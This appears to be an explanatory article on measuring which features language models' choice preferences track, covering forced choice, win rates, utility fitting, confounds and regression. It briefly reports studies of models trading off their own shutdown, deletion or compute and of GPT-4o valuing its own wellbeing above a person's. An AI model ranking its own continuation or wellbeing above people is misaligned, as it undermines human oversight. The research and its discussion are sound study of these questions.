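# Eliciting which features an AI system's preferences track

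## What it means for a preference to track a feature

Preference elicitation means inferring what an agent favours from its choices. Economists developed it to study consumers, and researchers now apply it to large language models. A typical study repeatedly offers a model two tasks, outcomes or products and records which one it picks. The model often picks one option much more than the other, but researchers can't tell why from the choices alone. A model that keeps choosing one kind of task may be responding to the topic, the difficulty, the length, the quality of the writing, or a feature nobody has considered.

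Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had 20 language models choose between pairs of assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work covering 44 occupations, and then start on the assignment they chose. Assignments from professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest, and real-estate assignments ranked lowest. The models may dislike real estate, or they may be avoiding local detail or vague instructions, which could be more common in the real-estate assignments than in the scientific ones. Wang and colleagues warn that features correlated with their labels could be driving the choices.

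The difference matters because rival explanations can fit every recorded choice but predict different choices in a new case. Suppose someone offers the model a clearly specified programming job for an estate agent. The model should avoid the job if the industry drives its choice, but readily accept it if vagueness does. An evaluator who has only the ranking of past assignments cannot tell which will happen.

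### Options, features, contexts and tracking

An *option* is one of the things the system chooses between, such as a task, an outcome or a product. A *feature* is a property of an option. Some features are either present or absent, and others, such as difficulty, come in degrees. The *context* is everything about the choice other than the options, including who asks, how they word the question and what job the system is doing. The wording of a task description is a feature of that option, but the wording of the question "which would you rather do?" is part of the context.

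Most studies rely on *forced choice*, a question that makes the system pick one of two options. Since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, the result is a *win rate*, the share of trials in which the system chooses an option over a given alternative. (Many studies then fit a utility model, which gives each option a score that predicts the win rates.)

A preference *tracks* a feature when changing that feature, and nothing else that matters, changes the choice. For a system with variable answers, this means a shift in the win rate larger than chance would produce. Most of the practical difficulty is in keeping everything else that matters fixed. For example, making a task harder usually makes its description longer too. If length also affects the system's choices, it is a *confound*, a second feature that changes along with the one under study and could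 explain the result. The simplest way to look for tracking is a *one-feature test*, which compares two versions of an option that are meant to differ in a single feature, though the experimenter may have changed more than they intended.

In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, each trial offered a model a choice between some number of items of one task and twice as many, and the model had to complete the version it picked. Three of the task types were tedious (converting temperatures, alphabetising words, writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). A model that tracked only length would pick the short version equally often in both groups once output lengths matched. The models usually picked the short version more often when the work was tedious, so length alone can't explain their choices. Whether tedium explains the rest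 is less certain, because the tedious tasks also have answers that anyone can check, while the creative ones are open-ended. A model that avoided work in which errors show would produce much the same pattern.

### Correlates, stated reasons and intended features

The most common mistake is to infer from a correlation that a preference tracks a feature. Wang and colleagues also had the models choose which of two questions to answer, labelled each question on 15 dimensions, and found that the models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Their analysis held the other 14 dimensions constant, but it could not control for features that nobody had labelled. Avoidance of unwelcome truths is therefore a good hypothesis, and testing it would require pairs of questions that differ in that respect and as little else as possible.

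Asking the system for its reasons does not settle which features its preferences track either. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) offers an unusually clean check because the experimenters trained new preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, then compared the weights the models reported with weights estimated from their choices. The two sets of weights correlated at .54 and .50, so the reports are informative but leave over 70% of the variation in the estimated weights unexplained. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares the attribute a model names with the one that a statistical analysis identifies as driving its choices. In the quarter of cases with the narrowest margins, the two disagreed 42% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from errors in the statistical analysis, since small errors in the fitted weights matter most when the margin is narrow.

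People have the same trouble. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studied people rating AI responses and found that the reasons they gave were only weakly associated with measured differences between the responses. The reasons were associated with how the raters perceived the responses.

A preference may not track the feature the system's designers intended. AI researchers call one such training failure goal misgeneralisation. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that the field usually describes it as a mismatch between the utility function a system learned and the one people intended. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found have no obvious source in training objectives. Developers reward models for doing tedious work, for instance. This argument rests on the lack of a visible cause, and the researchers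 could not check where the preferences came from because they had no access to the models before their final training. Still, it is reason enough to treat the designers' intention as a hypothesis about what a preference tracks. In *Self-Interpretability*, the experimenters confirmed by measurement that training had instilled the weights they intended.

### Dietrich and List's framework

Dietrich and List (2016) formalize the idea of tracking in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. They explain an agent's choices by a ranking of properties, whereas the classical theory of rational choice uses a ranking of options. They object that "because I preferred it" explains very little, and that a ranking of options yields no prediction for an option it doesn't contain. Their term "property" covers features and also facts about the context, which includes the menu of available options as well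 as the surroundings.

Their framework ascribes two things to an agent. A *motivational salience function* $M$ picks out, for each context $K$, the set $M(K)$ of properties the agent cares about in that context. A *fundamental preference relation* ranks bundles of properties. Write $P(x,K)$ for all the properties that option $x$ has in context $K$. The agent perceives $x$ only through the salient ones, as the bundle

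$$x_K = P(x,K) \cap M(K),$$

and chooses an option whose bundle ranks at least as high as the bundle of every other option on offer. A supermarket shopper might see one yoghurt as {low-fat, fruit-flavoured} and another as {full-fat, vanilla-flavoured, artificially sweetened}, and rank the first bundle higher. Whether the label has an even number of letters is also a property of the yoghurt, but it isn't in $M(K)$ and plays no part.

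Because the relation ranks whole bundles, nothing in the framework requires a property to add a fixed amount of value wherever it turns up. Sweetness could count for a yoghurt with fruit in it and against one without. (The stronger assumption, that the ranking by some features stays the same whatever fixed values the others take, goes by the name of preferential independence.)

Context can enter in two ways, and Dietrich and List illustrate both with guests choosing from a fruit basket.

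In *context-variance*, different properties matter in different contexts. For example, size matters to Chocoholic Coco only when the basket holds a chocolate-covered fruit. The smell then makes him hungry, and he takes the largest fruit available. Otherwise, he takes any fruit at random.

In *context-relatedness*, the salient properties themselves include facts about the context or about how an option relates to it. Polite Pauline never takes the last fruit of its kind if she can avoid it, and after that she prefers bigger fruit. She takes an apple from a basket of two small apples and one big banana, but she takes a banana if a second big banana is added. She cares about politeness and size in both cases, but whether taking a banana is polite depends on what else is in the basket.

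An agent can show both. Weak-willed William behaves like Pauline unless chocolate is present, in which case he stops being polite. Offered two small apples and a big banana, he takes an apple, but if a small chocolate-covered pear is added, he takes the banana. A naive observer of these two choices would conclude that William's liking for bananas depends on whether a pear is present.

The distinction also applies to language models. The abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes models adopting personas with "radically different preferences". For example, a model might pick explanatory tasks when instructed to be a tutor and editing tasks when instructed to be a copy-editor. Each role may change which features the model's preferences track, or the preferences may track a single relational feature in every role, the task's fit with that role. Only the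 second account lets an evaluator predict what the model will choose in a new role, such as travel agent, without testing it in that role.

The observed choices cannot show which of the two accounts is right. Dietrich and List prove that for every explanation in which salience shifts with the context, there is another that fits the same choices exactly and in which salience never shifts. Coco, for example, could care about size and the presence of chocolate in every context, and be indifferent among all bundles that lack chocolate. To choose between such explanations, they suggest keeping only properties that make an observable difference to choice, preferring the more parsimonious explanation, and using evidence other than choices, such as verbal reports. They guess that people may have better access to what they care about in a situation than to what in the situation made them care about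 it, so verbal reports may be better evidence of the first than of the second.

Two constraints keep the framework from explaining everything. First, if two contexts have the same context properties, the same properties must be salient in both, so anyone who claims that an agent's concerns shifted has to point to an accompanying change in the context. Second, the modeller must commit to a list of candidate properties. If the list may include properties as specific as "being this option in this context", the framework can explain any pattern of choices, but the explanation is empty. Dietrich and List compare drawing up the list to choosing the explanatory variables for a regression. An analysis can't show that preferences track a feature that isn't on the list.

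The same holds for contexts. Their boldest method of prediction extends an explanation to new contexts only if those contexts add no property that changes what the agent cares about. Someone who has never watched a shopper in a store with luxury goods cannot know how the presence of those goods would affect the shopper's preferences. Similarly, an evaluator who has run every trial with the same anonymous user cannot know how the AI system's preferences depend on who is asking.

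### Red cups and blue cups

In the blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Wolfgang Schwarz questions what it means for a property to be among those that matter. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. Why not say that the colour of the cup is the only property you care about? It predicts your choice correctly, although it is no part of your reason.

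As long as coffee is always red and tea always blue, more data of the same kind will not help. A thousand further choices of red-cupped coffee support both hypotheses equally. The experimenter has to separate the drink from the cup:

| Pair on offer | If only the drink matters | If only the colour matters | If both matter, the drink more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in red, tea in blue | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee |
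| Coffee in blue, tea in red | Coffee | Tea | Coffee |
| Coffee in red, coffee in blue | No preference | Red cup | Red cup |

The middle row separates the two simple hypotheses. It does not show that colour is irrelevant, because someone who cares about both features, but more about the drink, would also take the coffee. Only the bottom row reveals whether they care about colour. None of the three pairs tests whether cup colour matters for tea.

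Schwarz complains that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property salient. An appendix to their paper goes some way towards one. It calls a property "revealed motivationally salient" in a context if adding it to, or removing it from, one of two bundles changes the choice, in contexts that share the same context properties. This is what it means for a preference to track a property. The definition also explains why a result applies to the conditions that produced it. As Dietrich and List point out, choosing moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day is no evidence about whether sun protection matters to someone on a sunny day. But the definition works only if the observed contexts include the altered bundles. If coffee has always come in red cups, no reanalysis of past choices can show whether the preference tracks the coffee or the cup, so the evaluator needs to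 offer a new choice.

Tracking a feature is also different from valuing it for its own sake. In Schwarz's example, rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, and you would leave the umbrella at home if the rain stopped, but you care about the rain only because you want to stay warm and dry. Similarly, a model might track the stated difficulty of a task only because difficult tasks tend to need long answers. In that case, changing the difficulty while holding the answer length fixed would not change the model's preferences.

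### Whether language models have preferences at all

Some philosophers doubt that AI systems have preferences to measure. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) considers the question under different theories of mind. Interpretationists hold that a system has desires if its behaviour is complex enough that beliefs and desires explain it best. Dispositionalists hold a similar view, that a system has desires if it is disposed to act as if it had them. Representationalists also require internal states that represent the world and play the right causal part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because a slight change in a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving one goal. They sketch two replies but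 leave the question open. Each conversation might amount to a separate agent with its own desires, or a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind the varied outputs.

The experimental record is mixed as well. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off, including shutdown, deletion and loss of computing power. They found what they count as meaningful coherence in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off, and no detectable trade-off in 26. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favour equal splits when dividing money, but that changes in framing reliably move them towards larger payoffs. By contrast, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy on average, across seven models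 choosing among outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. These results are compatible, because a model can order simple outcomes consistently and still fail to weigh a threat of deletion against a reward.

A thinner notion of preference is enough for finding out what a choice depends on. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. If the disposition is stable enough to measure, an experimenter can vary a feature and see whether the choice changes, whatever the right theory of desire is. If rewording the question changes the choice, that helps show which contexts the disposition holds in. This thin reading also avoids a puzzle that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise about inferring preferences from behaviour, which is that the same choices could come from an agent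 trying to frustrate its own preferences. Someone who always takes the drink they like least still makes choices that track the drink.

Other conclusions need more than a disposition to choose. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a winning essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation would earn funding for an outcome the model had ranked high, or for one it had ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the work models did when simply urged to try harder 76.8% of the time. So a consistent ranking doesn't show that the top-ranked outcomes motivate the model. This matters for safety because, as Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a model cannot strategically pursue misaligned goals unless its preferences influence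 its behaviour. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* argues that moral status may depend on whether a model has internal states that encode how much it wants something and that help to drive its choices. A win rate alone cannot show that such states exist.

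## Setting up the choices and turning them into scores

A win rate depends on both the options and how the experimenter asks the question. Before the trials, the experimenter has to decide whether the system may decline to choose, whether it must carry out the option it picks, whether it may reason before answering, how often to repeat each question, and in what order to list the options. Once the trials are done, the experimenter uses a utility model to turn the win rates into scores.

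Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a large and much-disputed study of this kind. They offered 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. Each prompt asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to respond with only "A" or "B". The models therefore could not decline, had no room to reason, and did not have to act on their choice.

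### Declining, doing and reasoning

Forced choice gives the experimenter a usable answer on every trial, and it can bring out preferences too weak for the system to express unprompted. But a single answer of "A" looks the same whether the system strongly favours A or has no preference.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to questions about their stated preferences, and they gave one of those answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then dropped these answers because so many ties would have ruined the rankings they needed. That is a reasonable way to get a ranking, but the ranking covers only the pairs on which a model took a side. "Equal Preference" indicates indifference, while "Depends" suggests that the description left out something that matters. An experimenter looking for features should follow up a "Depends"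 answer by asking what the choice depends on.

The list of tasks can also include "do nothing." If that option's score is fixed at zero, a negative score means the system would rather skip the task. Without this option, the lowest-ranked task might still be one the system readily takes on.

The next decision is whether the system only chooses or also does what it chose. Asking only for a choice is easy and works for outcomes that nobody could arrange, such as an asteroid impact, but the choice has no consequences for the system. When the system has to complete the task it picks, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, choosing a long or tedious task means having to do it. This method only works for tasks the system can carry out itself, and each trial should start a new conversation so that earlier work does not influence the next choice.

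Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a Boston museum, and checked whether the answer matched the option with the highest fitted score. In the largest models, it did more than 60% of the time. This shows that the two ways of asking tend to agree, though the choices were hypothetical in both.

The third decision is whether the system answers at once or reasons first. A one-letter answer takes little compute and needs no interpretation. Some systems expose the probability of each letter, which gives the win rate for that prompt directly. Reasoning first is closer to how people use current models on difficult work, but it can change the result. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models rate cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism.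 Asking for a rationale before the rating significantly shifted the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions they tested.

A small test of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 found a similar sensitivity. The experimenter offered each model pairs from a list of twelve tasks, including harmless creative work, dangerous requests and "do nothing". In one format, the model replied in free text and a second model identified which task it had picked. In the other, the software forced the model to return one of the two options. Each task scored on the same side of "do nothing" in both formats, but the sizes of the scores differed substantially, and for some tasks the confidence intervals did not overlap.

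The test can't show whether the room to reason or the option to refuse explains the result, because free text gave the models both. Both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disfavoured. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need one version that allows only reasoning and another that allows only refusal. Free text does show how a model understood the question. For example, Haiku sometimes wrote that the requests looked like a test of whether it would cooperate with something harmful.

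### How many trials

Suppose a system has no preference between two options and picks each half the time. The standard error of a win rate $p$ over $n$ independent trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 20 trials at $p = 0.5$, this is $\sqrt{0.25/20} \approx 0.11$. In about a quarter of such experiments, a system with no preference will pick one option or the other at least 13 times out of 20, which an experimenter could mistake for a mild preference.

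Testing a feature needs more trials, because it usually compares two win rates, one for each version of the option, and both contain error. When both rates are near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$, where $n$ is the number of trials per version. With 20 trials per version, it is 0.16. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 200 trials per version, and a difference must still reach about 0.10 to pass the usual 95% threshold. Halving the error to 0.025 would take 800 trials per version.

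Mazeika and colleagues used only 20 trials per pair, ten in each order. That was enough for their purpose because they fitted all the scores together. Their default rule requires about 9,000 pairs for a list of 500 outcomes, so the average outcome appears in roughly 36 pairs and 700 trials. A test that uses 20 trials on a single pair doesn't have the benefit of this pooling.

Small samples also make a system look more decided than it is. Mazeika and colleagues measure average confidence, the share of answers that went to the more popular option in each pair. A program that answered at random scored 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 random answers seldom split exactly ten to ten. GPT-4o scored 90.3%, well above that baseline, but a score of 60% would have been barely above random.

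All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but they aren't when a language model runs at temperature 0, a common setting. *Temperature* controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. At temperature 0 the model gives its most probable answer every time, apart from small technical variations. If it assigns "A" a probability of 51%, it will answer "A" in all 20 trials, and the experimenter will record a win rate of 1 with no apparent error. Khan and colleagues ran most of their experiments at temperature 0 and averaged three repeats of each query, which adds very little to a single run.

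Mazeika and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which avoids this problem. Even so, 200 samples from one prompt measure only that prompt, not a different wording or another pair of tasks that differ in the same feature. It is usually better to spread the trials over several wordings and pairs. Trials that share a wording or a pair will tend to give similar results, so the analysis should group them when calculating the error.

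### Both option orders

Many models favour an answer because of its position or its letter. The standard remedy is to run every pair in both orders and pool the results. This removes the bias from the average, but it can make quite different systems look alike:

| System | Picks X when X is first | Picks X when X is second | Pooled win rate of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 |
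| Picks at random | about 5 of 10 | about 5 of 10 | about 0.5 |
| Favours X, with a pull towards the first option | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.7 |
| Favours X, with no such pull | about 7 of 10 | about 7 of 10 | about 0.7 |

The first system may not have read the options at all, but pooling both orders gives it the same score as a perfectly indifferent system.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is usually the right score, because models express indifference by always picking the same letter. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. The letter determined the choice only when the options were close in value. Pooling the orders also made the fitted scores better at predicting choices on pairs left out of the fitting, across a wide range of models.

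This is good evidence that order bias need not hide a strong preference, but weaker evidence of indifference. A model that slightly preferred the car to $3,000, but had a stronger bias towards the letter A, would have given the same answers. So a pooled win rate of 0.5 may mean only that any preference was too weak to overcome the bias. This matters a great deal in a one-feature test, where the two options are nearly identical and any preference is likely to be small. The experimenter should report the two orders separately. If the answers are all "A", their probabilities may still differ, for example 99% for "A" in one order and 90% in the other.

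### From win rates to scores

A list of win rates covers only the pairs that the experimenter tried, whereas a utility model also predicts the rest. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each option as a quantity that varies from trial to trial. Option $x$ has a mean $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and its value follows a normal distribution. The system picks whichever option has the higher value on that trial, so

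$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $P(x \succ y)$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the probability is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.76$.

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, gives each option a single rating $R$:

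$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_y - R_x)/400}}.$$

A gap of 200 points gives $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, which is also about 0.76. (The Bradley–Terry model, used in the test of GPT-5 mini and Haiku, is the same formula on a different scale.)

The two methods agree closely when all options are equally variable, but diverge when some are treated less consistently than others. If the means still differ by 1 but both variances rise to 4, the Thurstonian probability falls to 0.64. Elo has no separate term for variability, so it would have to represent the same win rate as a smaller gap in scores. The Thurstonian model is therefore more flexible, but it has twice as many numbers to estimate.

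In either system, only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. Very large gaps are hard to measure. An option that wins all 20 of its trials could be slightly or far ahead of one that wins 19, so a feature is easier to study in options that win about half the time.

Occasional random answers also distort large gaps between scores. If a system answers at random on 10% of trials, an option it would otherwise always choose wins only 95% of all trials. A Thurstonian fit with unit variances would put that gap at about 2.3, when the true gap could be far larger. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for these lapses by estimating their rate alongside the preferences.

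### What Utility Engineering found

Trying every pair of 500 outcomes would take almost 125,000 comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues instead started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted scores to the results. They then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had close scores and had appeared in few comparisons, refitting the scores after each round. Close pairs are the most informative because the result is easy to predict when the scores are far apart.

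Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more consistently. No set of scores can reproduce a preference cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The probability of a cycle in a random trio of outcomes fell sharply with scale and was below 1% in the largest models. The scores also predicted choices better in more capable models. In the version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference, the scores predicted GPT-4o's favoured option in 92.0% of pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that chose at random.

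The most controversial results were the exchange rates. Here the outcomes were quantities of a good, such as some number of people from a given country saved from terminal illness. For each good $X$, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores for different quantities $N$,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

and then looked for quantities of two goods with equal scores. They left out any good whose scores did not fit the curve well. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

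These ratios may sound more extreme than the choices behind them. If the curves for two countries have the same slope $a$, an exchange rate of ten to one means that the scores for equal numbers of people differ by $a \ln 10$, or about $2.3a$. With a slope of 1 and variances of 1, the model would save the favoured group in 95% of trials. With a slope of 0.2 and the same variances, it would do so in 63%. When the slope is shallow, the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices, so it takes a huge number of lives to offset even a slight lean towards one country. Reports of an exchange rate should therefore include the win rate at equal quantities. Exchange rates also shift with the wording of the question.

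Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected their scores, and showed the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed capitalisation, spacing and punctuation, added typos, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels A and B with colours, numbers and other letters. They also placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated software work. The scores correlated strongly across versions in every case. In a separate check, the average scores hardly changed with temperature (the correlations were above 0.99), though GPT-4o's were more sensitive to the number of samples.

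This makes it unlikely that the broad ranking is an accident of one prompt. But a high correlation over a varied list mostly reflects agreement about options that are far apart. Options with similar scores can swap ranks without lowering the correlation much, and lives in two different countries may well have similar scores. None of the variations let the model give a neutral answer, so the checks don't show what would happen if it could.

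### Do forced choices manufacture preferences?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* objected that the forced-choice format creates the preferences. A person forced to choose between saving people from one country or another might reject the question but pick an answer because the format required one, and never act on it. A language model could be doing the same.

Khan and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with the same set of 11 countries. They asked it to rate its preference between each pair of countries on two scales. The first had four points, all of which favoured one side, and GPT-4o's answers produced a ranking of countries. The second had five points, with "No preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair. They concluded that outputs of this kind are largely constructed in response to the method of asking. (They averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates,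 so their ranking can't confirm the size of the original ratios.)

In online discussion, the researchers replied that forced choice is a standard tool in behavioural economics and that it handles indifference correctly. An indifferent system will pick at random or always choose the same letter. Either way, each option's pooled win rate is 0.5, and the utility model gives the two options equal scores. Another participant argued that arbitrary answers would not form such a consistent ordering. A critic answered that the ordering might be consistent in this format but not carry over to others. The paper's lead author accepted that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

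The reply rebuts the claim that forced choice creates preferences out of nothing. If GPT-4o had been completely indifferent, the four-point scale should have produced equal scores for all the countries. It didn't, so something about the countries influenced the answers. This doesn't show that the same thing would influence GPT-4o when it is free to treat the countries equally, and on the five-point scale it had no visible influence.

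The neutral answers are not conclusive either. Developers train models to treat people of different nationalities equally, so "no preference" may be the expected answer to a sensitive question, whatever the model would do elsewhere. One test is to keep the neutral answer available and raise the number of lives on one side until the model stops choosing it. If GPT-4o stopped at two to one whichever country had more lives at stake, that would support equal valuation. If it stopped at two to one when Japan had more lives at stake, but only at twenty to one when the United States did, that would show a bias even with a neutral answer available.

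## Finding candidate features in existing choices

A utility model shows which options a system favours, but not which features to test. Evaluators usually start by analysing choices they already have. They score a large, varied set of options, rate each option on a list of features, and check which ratings predict the scores. This produces a shortlist of features that might drive the choices.

### Where the list comes from

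The simplest source is the evaluator's own knowledge. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied how language models choose between numbers, baby names and fictional cities. They started with features that earlier research had identified, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to suggest more, and ended up with 29. A program can calculate most of these from the text or from public records, such as a name's length, its share of vowels, or its popularity among babies born in 2020. (The title refers to the share of soft sounds, as in "bouba", rather than sharp ones, as in "kiki".)

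Other features only become visible once the options exist, because nobody would think to list them in advance. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the list of 200 cities, it produced runs of names on a theme, such as gemstones, seasons, chess strategy and worlds from the video game The Sims 4. Blumer and colleagues had a model sort the list into these themes. Under almost every wording of the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured ancient cities, mythology and The Sims over medieval trades and chess.

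Evaluators can also take features from inside the model. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's internal activity into many components, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. In its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a component that is active on intellectual tasks with several parts and whose activity had a correlation of 0.47 with the model's preferences. The evaluator doesn't have to think of such a feature beforehand, but still has to interpret it. "Intellectual" and "with several parts" are different features, and the preference might track only one of them.

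### Anthropic's study of 3,600 tasks

The Mythos Preview study is one of the largest published first passes. Anthropic included it in the model's system card, the report released with the model, in April 2026. A language model wrote the study's 3,600 tasks, and Anthropic filtered them for realism. Of these, 3,170 were based on real usage, including coding, writing, analysis and everyday questions. The other 430 covered unusual cases, such as harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a topic of its choosing.

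Anthropic offered models two tasks at a time, asked them to complete the one they preferred, and calculated an Elo rating for each task over 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament. Each round matches tasks that have done about equally well so far. If every task appears once per round, 50 rounds take 90,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take almost 6.5 million. A separate model rated each task on seven dimensions, including harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

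Judgments of helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the Elo ratings best. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's preferences correlated most strongly with difficulty, and it was the only model with a statistically significant positive correlation between preference and agency. The correlation with difficulty also appeared to be stronger in more capable models.

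That trend has at least two possible explanations. More capable models may care more about difficulty, or they may simply choose more consistently, as Mazeika and colleagues found larger models do. Random choices add noise to the Elo ratings, which weakens their correlation with every feature. If consistency were the whole explanation, a model's correlations with all the features should grow in proportion, so it's worth checking the other correlations before concluding that more capable models care more about difficulty.

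The strength of a correlation also depends on which tasks are in the set. Suppose each extra point of harm lowers a task's score by the same amount. A set with hardly any harmful tasks will still show a weak correlation, because harm barely varies and other differences between tasks account for most of the variation in scores. Adding a few hundred harmful tasks will strengthen the correlation without any change in the model. So harmlessness can be among the best predictors in Anthropic's set without explaining much about choices between ordinary coding requests.

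The tasks at the top and bottom of the ranking also suggest features to add to the list, such as what is at stake or whether the person asking has a grudge. One of Mythos Preview's highest-rated tasks was to help a worried owner understand a dog's abnormal blood results before calling the vet. One of the lowest was to help a car dealership employee wreck a customer's car and make it look like mechanical failure. Each of these tasks combines several features, though. The dog owner's request is difficult, useful, urgent and emotional, while the employee's involves harm, secrecy and revenge.

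### Difficulty, novelty or complexity

Anthropic's difficulty scale runs from 0, for a lookup or a one-word answer, to 10, for research-level work. Across the 3,600 tasks, difficulty correlated at 0.76 with judged novelty and at 0.83 with complexity. Squaring these correlations shows that difficulty shares about 58% of its variation with novelty and 69% with complexity.

A correlation between preference and difficulty therefore can't show which of the three the model's preferences track. Suppose that difficulty correlates with Elo at 0.40, a figure chosen only for illustration. A preference for any one of the three features could produce that result:

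| The only feature tracked | Its own correlation with Elo | Correlation between difficulty and Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Complexity | 0.48 | 0.48 × 0.83 ≈ 0.40 |
| Novelty | 0.53 | 0.53 × 0.76 ≈ 0.40 |

The multiplication assumes that difficulty is linked to Elo only through the tracked feature. If that were true and the ratings were perfect, the tracked feature would have the highest correlation with Elo of the three. With imperfect ratings, the feature with the highest correlation may just be the one the judge rates most accurately.

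Anthropic interprets the result as "a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones", which fits all three features. This is a sensible way to report a cluster of features that the data can't separate. But it gives no prediction for a task that is difficult without being novel or complex, such as multiplying two twelve-digit numbers without a calculator. Tasks like that are what an evaluator should add to the set, along with novel tasks that are easy and complex tasks that are routine. (Anthropic's follow-up experiments on language-building tasks pointed to complexity and novelty rather than the subject matter.)

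### What regression can repair

The standard way to separate correlated features is to put them all into one regression:

$$\text{Elo} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{difficulty} + b_2\,\text{novelty} + b_3\,\text{complexity} + \text{error}.$$

Here $b_1$ estimates how much the score changes with difficulty when novelty and complexity stay the same. The estimate relies on tasks whose difficulty ratings differ from what their novelty and complexity ratings would predict.

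*Collinearity*, the name for strong correlation between the predictors, makes the estimates less precise. It multiplies the variance of $b_1$ by

$$\frac{1}{1-R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variation in difficulty that the other predictors account for. With complexity as the only other predictor, this comes to $1/(1-0.69)$, or about 3.2. Anthropic's 3,600 tasks would then be about as informative as 1,100 tasks with uncorrelated ratings. Adding novelty would increase the loss, but a set this large can absorb it. In a study of 100 tasks, the same correlations would leave the evaluator with about 31 tasks' worth of information.

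Errors in the ratings are a worse problem, because more data doesn't remove them. Suppose a model's preferences track only complexity, and correlate with it at 0.50. The judge's complexity ratings correlate with true complexity at 0.90. Suppose also that difficulty correlates with those ratings at 0.83, as in Anthropic's data, and that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to difficulty. Difficulty then correlates with true complexity at 0.83/0.90, or about 0.92, so it is a slightly better guide to complexity than the complexity ratings.

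In a regression on both features, with every variable in standard units, difficulty gets a larger coefficient (0.28) than complexity (0.22), even though the model ignores difficulty. With 3,600 tasks, the coefficient for difficulty would be more than ten standard errors from zero, so a significance test would give the evaluator no reason to doubt it.

A straight-line regression can also miss a preference for tasks of middling difficulty, because the scores rise and then fall as difficulty increases, and the two trends can cancel out. Plotting the average score at each level of difficulty is an easy way to catch this.

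### When win rates and regressions disagree

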